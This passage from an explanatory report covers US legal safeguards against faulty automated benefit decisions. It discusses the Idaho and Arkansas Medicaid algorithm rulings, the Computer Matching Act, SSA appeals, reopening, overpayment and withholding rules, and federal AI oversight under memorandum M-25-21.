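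The court applied the *Mathews* factors to the booklet and found that the risk of an undiscovered scoring mistake outweighed the publisher's commercial interest. It ordered the state to define "health and safety" in writing, give reasons for refusals, let participants use the relevant pages of the booklet and find each participant a competent helper for the appeal. It also held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process. The court did not ban the tool or require it to be perfect. Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, the court told the state to work out improvements and regular testing with the participants' lawyers.

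Idaho later considered a different assessment tool, whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. A federal magistrate judge ruled that it was unconstitutional to withhold the manual throughout the process, including appeals, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Judge Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023).

### Arkansas and the missing consultation

Arkansas lost a similar dispute on a narrower point. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid received. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed allowance, and many lost hours. Bradley Ledgerwood and others sued in the state courts. The dispute exposed a rule error in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which gave many people the wrong hours.

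In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm because the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the department had not given the public proper notice of the change and a chance to comment, as state law requires for a new rule. The trial judge made the order permanent in 2018.

The court based its ruling on how Arkansas had adopted the formula and did not require the formula to be accurate, so the state could replace it after a proper consultation. But this kind of claim is much easier to prove than a defect in the code. If it succeeds, it also protects everyone the formula affects, including people who never appealed.

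### The Computer Matching Act

Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988 to control comparisons between government databases. It covers computerised matches between two or more sets of federal personal records, or between federal and state or local records, when the purpose is to check eligibility for a federal benefit or recover money.

An agency may not cut, suspend or refuse a payment because of such a match until it has independently verified the information. It must then tell the person what it found and give them time to reply, which is 30 days unless the benefit programme sets its own deadline. For income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when. MiDAS got the timing wrong by spreading wages evenly over a quarter, but the Act probably would not have applied in Michigan because the state was comparing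 its own records.

A board within the agency can waive independent verification if the data only identify a person and the amount of another federal benefit, and are very likely to be accurate. An agency may also act sooner to protect public health or safety. The Act does not cover statistical research, SSA's matches with prison records or most matches an agency makes using only its own files.

The Act therefore does not cover extracting a wage from Mr Reyes's payslip, because the software reads one document and compares no databases. If SSA then compared the $845 with a state's wage records under a matching programme, the Act would apply to any resulting cut in his benefit. A misread document can do as much harm as a false match, so this is a gap in the law, although SSI's rules on notice and appeals partly fill it.

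### From SSA's notice to federal court

A person who disagrees with an SSA decision normally has four chances to challenge it. They must make each challenge within 60 days of receiving the previous decision, and SSA assumes that a letter arrives five days after its date. SSA can accept a late request if there is a good reason.

| Stage | Who decides | Does payment continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | An official who took no part in the first decision | SSI continues at the old rate after an appeal within 10 days of the notice. Disability benefits that SSA is ending on medical grounds can also continue, if the person asks within 10 days |
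| Hearing | An administrative law judge | Only when SSA is ending disability benefits on medical grounds, and the person asks again within 10 days |
| Appeals Council | SSA's own review body | Generally no |
| Federal district court | A judge outside SSA | Generally no |

After *Mathews*, Congress gave people the right to keep their disability payments until the hearing decision. A person who then loses may have to repay the money. Mr Reyes has 60 days to appeal but only ten to protect his income, so he could appeal on time and still lose $180 a month while he waits.

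The payslip should settle his case at reconsideration. A judge can take new evidence at a hearing and decide the claim afresh. The Appeals Council may refuse to review the judge's decision, and the claimant can then go to court. The court accepts SSA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, rather than deciding the claim afresh, and it often sends a faulty decision back to SSA.

A hidden error in the rules SSA applies may excuse claimants from these steps. In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), SSA had refused benefits to people with serious mental illness under an unlawful, undisclosed internal policy. The Supreme Court allowed claimants to join the case even if they had missed the 60-day limit or had not finished SSA's appeals, because they could not have known about the policy. People harmed by a hidden fault in SSA's software could make the same argument, though they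 might have to show that the fault worked like a policy rather than a series of separate mistakes.

### Reopening an old decision

Once the time for appeal has passed, SSA's rules on administrative finality limit how far back the agency can go to change a decision. These rules protect claimants from late demands for repayment, but they also prevent some late corrections.

| | Retirement, survivors' and disability insurance | SSI |
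|---|---|---|
| For any reason | 12 months | 12 months |
| For good cause, such as new evidence or an obvious error | 4 years | 2 years |
| For fraud or similar fault | No limit | No limit |
| To correct a clerical or obvious error that harmed the claimant | No limit | No separate rule |

An error is obvious in this sense if the evidence SSA had at the time plainly shows that the decision was wrong. A misread payslip should qualify, since the right wage is on the file. A disability insurance claimant could therefore ask for a correction even after ten years. Mr Reyes receives SSI, so he would normally have only two years. DWP, by contrast, can correct its own errors at any time.

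A later change in how SSA interprets the law is not good cause for reopening a decision. The Supreme Court held in *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) that federal courts generally cannot review a refusal to reopen unless the claimant raises a constitutional issue.

### When the agency overpays

SSA can demand repayment even when the overpayment was entirely its own fault. According to International Business Times UK's *US Seniors Could Lose Half Their Social Security Cheques*, Bill Sweeney of AARP, which represents older Americans, argued that the agency was often to blame for the errors that caused these debts.

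A person can ask for reconsideration if they dispute the debt, or for a waiver if they accept it but cannot reasonably repay it. There is no deadline for requesting a waiver. SSA must grant one if the person was without fault and recovery would either defeat the purpose of the benefit or be unfair ("against equity and good conscience"). For SSI, it can also waive a debt too small to be worth the cost of recovery.

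People are at fault if they gave false information, withheld something important or accepted money they should have known was wrong. Someone who sent a correct payslip and received slightly too much would have a good case that they were not at fault, but someone whose payment suddenly doubled would not. Recovery defeats the purpose of the benefit if the person needs the income for ordinary living costs. Recovery is unfair if, for example, the person gave up something valuable because of the payment.

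If a person relied on SSA's wrong explanation of the law, SSA treats them as without fault and waives recovery of the overpayment without examining their finances.

### How much SSA withholds

SSA recovers most debts by withholding money from later benefits, and it has changed the default withholding rate three times since the start of 2024. In March 2024, *SSA Eliminates Overpayment Burden for Social Security Beneficiaries* (Bystry, 2024) announced a cut from 100% of the monthly benefit to 10% or $10, whichever was greater. A year later, *Social Security to Reinstate Overpayment Recovery Rate* (Social Security Administration, 2025) announced a return to 100%, which the agency's actuaries expected to recover about $7 billion more over a decade. The agency then lowered the rate to 50% for notices sent from 25 April 2025.

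For a retired person with a benefit of $1,500 a month and a debt of $6,000, the three rates would mean:

| Default rate | Withheld each month | Left each month | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 | $1,350 | 40 months |
| 50% | $750 | $750 | 8 months |
| 100% | $1,500 | $0 | 4 months |

The 50% rate covers retirement, survivors' and disability insurance. SSI recipients still lose 10%, a limit that Congress set and SSA cannot raise by itself. The Social Security Administration's staff instruction of August 2025, *Change to Title II Overpayment Default Benefit Withholding Rate to 50 Percent*, gives the details. People whose notices date from before 25 April 2025 keep the 10% rate unless they are overpaid again, in which case the 50% rate applies to all their debts. A small new error by SSA could therefore sharply increase the repayments on an old debt. The 50% cap does not apply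 to people whom SSA has found to have committed fraud or similar fault.

The instruction was due to expire on 28 June 2026. Empire Justice Center still described 50% as current policy in a newsletter published after April 2026, so the rate was probably still in force at the end of the year.

ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Sends Emergency Message Backing Down on 100% Clawbacks* (2025) reports that people have 90 days to ask for a lower rate, reconsideration or a waiver before SSA starts withholding. The limit for requesting reconsideration is 60 days, so anyone who disputes the debt itself should work to that shorter limit. SSA stops collecting while it considers a request for reconsideration or a waiver. Its staff must follow the procedure for offering a personal conference before they refuse a waiver.

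### The White House rules on high-impact AI

Appeals and waivers help people after a mistake. The White House budget office, OMB, also requires federal agencies to test some AI tools before using them. Its director set out the rules on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding a claim, continued eligibility or a benefit penalty, or for detecting benefit fraud. An employee's involvement does not by itself remove a tool from this class. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

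- test the tool before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use;
- assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not develop it review the assessment;
- monitor it for harm and for changes in performance;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
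- take account of feedback from users and the public.

An agency may use its existing appeal system for this purpose. SSA could therefore meet that requirement with the four stages in the table, even if it never disclosed in its notices that it had used software to read the evidence.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the tool. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it each year and publish a summary.

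The largest gap in M-25-21 is its definition of AI, which excludes software that follows only rules written by people. The program that awards VA survivors' benefits appears to fall outside the memorandum for this reason, although it grants claims with no human involvement. An outdated earnings limit in SSA's code would also fall outside it. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to a state's own Medicaid formula or food-assistance tool.

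### Whether SSA complies

SSA has published an AI strategy, a compliance plan and a list of its AI uses, as the memorandum requires. In August, Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) asked for comments on the strategy by 28 September. These documents are evidence that SSA has met its duties to plan and publish, but they do not show that it adequately tested the nine tools it classes as high-impact. Showing that would require test results and impact assessments for each tool.

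For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the April deadline, but the article does not mention SSA. VA said it had complied and filled in the required entries for 90 high-impact tools in use, after withdrawing four others or moving them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some high-impact tools as not high-impact, which exempted those tools from the requirements. Some of these changes may have been correct, but agencies classify their own tools, so a fall in the number of high-impact uses is poor evidence that the tools have become safer.

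### The task force's stricter proposals

The 2025 report of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits calls for more than M-25-21 requires. It proposes oversight from inside and outside SSA and independent evaluation of the tools, whereas the memorandum allows the independent reviewer to be another SSA employee. The report also calls for tools that people can explain and test, while the memorandum encourages agencies to favour more explainable models "where possible".

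The National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* reports the task force's view that, until the safeguards are in place, SSA should not cut staff in the expectation that AI will replace them. The memorandum has no equivalent advice. Human review needs enough staff to carry it out, as SSA's backlog of earnings alerts shows.

The stricter proposals would cost more and could delay useful tools. Delay also harms disability claimants, who face long waits for a decision. Independent evaluation is still worth the expense and delay for any tool that selects which evidence an adjudicator reads, because it is so hard to notice what the tool leaves out.

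### What a claimant can enforce

| Duty | Can a claimant enforce it in court? |
|---|---|
| Pay the correct SSA benefit | Yes, normally after SSA's internal appeals |
| Give fair notice and a chance to object | Yes, under the Constitution |
| Consult the public on a new state formula | Yes, where state law requires it, as in Arkansas |
| Verify a computer match before a cut | Against a federal agency, but with damages only for intentional or wilful breaches |
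| Test and monitor high-impact AI under M-25-21 | No |
| Follow the task force's principles | No |

M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public. Section 701(b) of the PACT Act probably helps an individual survivor little more, since it required VA to send a plan to Congress. But failure to follow M-25-21 could help a claimant indirectly. The Idaho court treated the lack of testing as a reason to doubt the budget tool, and a claimant could likewise cite missing SSA tests to show a high risk of error.

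People who enforce their right to notice do not always receive compensation. The order in Idaho restored future budgets but could not compensate people for care they had already missed, because federal courts cannot usually order a state to pay for past losses. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officials for damages after SSA had wrongly ended their disability benefits. They could recover the unpaid benefits, but nothing for the hardship of going without them. Michigan's highest court, by contrast, allowed damages over the false fraud findings.

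Claims under the Medicaid Act have also become less certain. The appeals court in the Idaho case assumed, without deciding, that participants could sue to enforce the Act's rules on fair hearings. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that patients cannot sue to enforce a different part of the Act, and set a demanding test for such claims. A person whose state cuts Medicaid services without explanation now has a stronger claim under due process than under the Act.
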